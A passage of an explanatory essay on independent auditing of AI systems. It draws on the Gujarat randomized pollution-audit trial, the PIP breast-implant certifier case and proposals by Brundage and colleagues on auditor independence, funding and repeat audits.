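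The physical weakness matters more for an audit than for most uses, because an auditor may be worried about the company that owns the building where the server is kept, while a bank that rents a secure server mainly worries about outsiders. Like a cryptographic proof, attestation can show which program ran but not whether the program works well.

### Findings with an expiry date

None of these tools keeps an old finding true after an update. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one fails. The hiring program's certificate might cover version 4.2, with its current instructions and cut-off, for ward-nurse applications in Britain. It would lapse after a year, or sooner if any of these changed.

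Different parts of a company change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as management periodically and in depth, review the system again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily.

Monitoring results in use can be slow to reveal a change. Suppose an update cuts the share of men the program puts forward from 22% to 15%, while the share of women stays at 25%. The impact ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.60. With 400 male and 600 female applicants a year, the hospital would need about eleven months of data before the 95% interval for the ratio lay entirely below 0.8. A vendor that pooled results from 50 such hospitals would have enough data in about a week, although pooling could hide a problem at one of them.

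Running last year's 1,000 applications through the new version and comparing the scores would be much faster and might take minutes. This would show any change in how the program treats those applicants, but not a change in who applies, so the hospital would still need to watch its results.

The hardest part is deciding which updates should cancel a finding. If every update cancels it, a vendor that fixes small faults each week could never hold a valid certificate, and might put off security fixes to keep one. If the vendor decides, it can call any change minor. A reasonable compromise would be for the auditor to keep a secret set of applications and run them through the system after every update. The finding would lapse if the impact ratio, or more than an agreed share of the scores, moved beyond limits set in advance.

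## Independence: whether the checker can be trusted

An auditor who can cancel the hiring program's certificate has a lot of power over the vendor, but the vendor usually pays her and can hire someone else next year. Even if she never lies, she may find the vendor's explanation reasonable whenever a result is close.

A checker's independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, who sets the scope of their work, who decides what they may publish, and who checks them. A checker can be independent in some of these respects but not others. A university researcher who takes no money from the vendor may still need its permission to see the records. A court could enforce Guidehouse's right to information from Meta, but Meta had proposed Guidehouse for the job.

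### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have yearly audits. Many plants hired a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

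Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system:

- A random draw decided who audited each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced, typically about ten days later, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
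- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, again without warning.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

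The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did either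 to plants just over it.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

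Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, with fixed fees, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment and bar auditors from checking projects in which they have a financial interest. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and some clauses still mention audits assigned by the project's owner.

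### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Gujarat's plants could choose a lenient auditor, but the PIP breast implant scandal shows that a certifier can fail even when there is no evidence that it was trying to please its client. According to findings from a criminal investigation, which France's highest civil court relied on (Cour de cassation, 2023), PIP bought none of the approved silicone gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but had not falsified the records for the approved gel. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, had checked the purchasing department, so they could have compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it made.

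PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. The appeal court concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud and simply asking the gel's supplier would have confirmed it.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials and allow for old stock. It said this made sense only if they already suspected something. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland had also maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could similarly say that its job was to inspect the management system, not the hiring program.

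French courts took years to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. One court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered payments of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding of negligence but quashed its ruling on damages. The Aix court had held the certifier responsible from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

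TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the appeal courts had reached very different decisions. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that two rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable.

The 2023 ruling was about carelessness and did not find that TÜV Rheinland had gone easy on PIP to keep its business. So the case is weak evidence about who should pay auditors, but good evidence for surprise visits and for letting auditors look beyond their usual checklist. It also suggests that the threat of a lawsuit is a slow way to keep certifiers careful, since the courts were still deciding damages 13 years after the fraud came to light.

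### Audit-washing

In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned about *audit-washing*, in which a weak audit makes a bad AI system look acceptable. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that relying on audits could also entrench those companies' power and distract from stronger regulation.

Suppose 20 of 100 hiring programs discriminate unlawfully. A strict auditor passes all 80 good programs and catches 16 of the bad ones, so about 5% of the programs that pass are bad. A lenient auditor also passes all the good programs but catches only one bad one, so about 19% of the programs that pass are bad, compared with 20% if nobody had checked. A hospital buying one of these programs can't tell from the word "audited" which auditor the vendor used, so a vendor with a bad program has a strong incentive to choose the lenient one.

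An honest auditor can also contribute to audit-washing if the vendor asks her to compare how the system treats men and women and she never checks for differences by age. Paying her from a central fund would not prevent this unless someone other than the vendor also set the scope of the audit.

AI Now's worry that legislators might pass an audit law instead of a ban or a strict limit is harder to test, because without the audit law they might have passed nothing. New York City's hiring law fits this worry, but Meta's settlement shows that a check can also support a binding limit.

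### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues accept much of the objection and warn that audits can become "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they check. They want lead auditors to own no shares directly in those companies, and everyone on the audit team to disclose any shares they hold. They also want people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and audit firms to keep consulting separate from auditing. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for favourable terms.

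They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. If a firm's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would get an average of about 17% of its fees from each.

An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but she may still want next year's contract. Taking no fee doesn't fully solve this problem, because a nonprofit that studies AI models still needs developers to give it access. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure more than a different source of funding would.

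For funding, they suggest payments from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or fees from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026. They think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. (Two of the coauthors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which offers a certification for AI agents.) But insurers lose money only on harms that lead to claims. If rejected nurses never learn that the program marked them down for their age, the insurer has little reason to pay someone to find out. A regulator's pool seems better for harms like this and is also closer to what worked in Gujarat.

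The proposals also include accreditation for auditors, with extra qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity, and an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Repeating audits seems the most important of all these proposals, since Gujarat already had certification and limits on repeat work for the same client when its auditors were misreporting pollution.

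### Auditors who want rules for auditors

The White House accord includes almost none of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's safety controls and then issue a favourable report on them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews.

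Three days later, a technology auditor made a similar request in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both pieces serve their authors' commercial interests. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably get more work from rules that favour accredited firms. But the complaint about undercutting is plausible, since economists who weren't selling audits found that plants in Gujarat were buying them for less than it cost to do them properly.

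### How many assessors there are

Even good rules would need enough people to carry them out. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Many more firms check ordinary business software, but their number is little evidence of their skills.

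Shea Brown works for BABL AI, which sells AI audits and certifies auditors. Brown (2026) writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that people who can test an AI system often lack training in assurance, while trained auditors often can't test one. During the first audits under the Digital Services Act, the large accountancy firms could check whether platforms had followed their procedures but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, partly because they lacked agreed criteria.

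ISACA, an association for technology auditors, offers a qualification in AI auditing, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. The British government has convened a group to work on its planned code of ethics and skills framework. These efforts could help a hospital rule out an incompetent auditor, but a qualified auditor may still want to please the client.

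Brown argues that AI auditors should adopt the accounting profession's rules on independence instead of inventing new ones, and should focus on criteria. This would save time, and the lack of criteria is a serious problem. But the accounting standard Brown recommends lets the company responsible for a system commission its own audit, so it leaves in place the conflict of interest that did so much damage in Gujarat.

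*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a draft method for assessing AI systems, made up of interview questions, a chart of responsibilities, a scale for rating a system against good practice, and a report template. The researchers tried it on a large company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and then interviewed six experts. The trials revealed problems specific to each system. But the team that designed the method also ran both trials, and did not try to show that better procedures lead to better results. A stronger test would have two separate teams examine the same system and see whether they agreed.

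### What carries over from Gujarat

| | Old system in Gujarat | Trial system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company |
| Who sets the scope | The state | The state | Left open |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Left open |
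| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, in theory | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Nobody specified |

Randomly assigning auditors would be easiest to copy for hiring software. A regulator could draw an auditor from a list of approved firms, charge every vendor a fixed fee, and pay the auditor from the proceeds. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and Britain alone has twice as many specialists in AI assurance. For frontier models, a regulator might have only three or four organisations to draw from, and each new auditor would need weeks to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

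The company would also have to accept whichever auditor was drawn, so the law would have to require the audit. The Digital Services Act already requires one but lets the platform choose the auditor, so the EU could add a random draw without creating a new kind of audit. A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance, though. Gujarat could close a plant that filed no audit, yet about three in ten plants in the trial filed none in a typical year, often claiming that the rule didn't apply to them.

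Repeating a measurement is a good way to check an auditor if two honest people would measure the same thing in the same way. A second auditor with the hospital's records should get exactly the same impact ratio as the first. If she used a new sample of 1,000 applicants, her ratio could easily differ by 0.15 through chance, so a single mismatch would prove little. Over 25 audits, however, the average difference due to chance would be only about 0.03, so an auditor whose ratios were on average 0.08 too favourable would be noticeable.

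Even a modest number of repeat audits could deter fraud. If an auditor faked five audits and the regulator had a 20% chance of repeating each one, it would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one fake. The vendor would have to keep a copy of the version that the first auditor tested, because otherwise the second auditor might test an updated version.

Checking one auditor against a second works much less well for a question like whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because two unbiased auditors could disagree. Paying the first auditor a bonus for agreeing with the second would also reward guessing what most people in the field believe, which might be wrong. A regulator could still commission two separate opinions and publish both, but it couldn't treat either as the correct answer.

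Independence may matter most for these open questions, because an auditor can favour her client without falsifying anything. Gujarat's auditors had to report a false number to help a plant that exceeded the limit, but an AI auditor can choose an easier test, accept a generous assumption or leave out a group of applicants, and defend each choice. A regulator can reduce this freedom by fixing the measure, the groups and the data in advance, as it could for the hiring program. Where nobody yet knows how to do that, assigning auditors at random and paying them independently of their clients would still remove a reason to be lenient, but repeating the measurements could not show whether they had been lenient.

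The last condition is that a regulator acts on what auditors find. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that risked being shut down or losing their power supply. New York's hiring law attaches no penalty to a bad impact ratio, so randomly assigning auditors there might produce more accurate ratios without changing many hiring tools.
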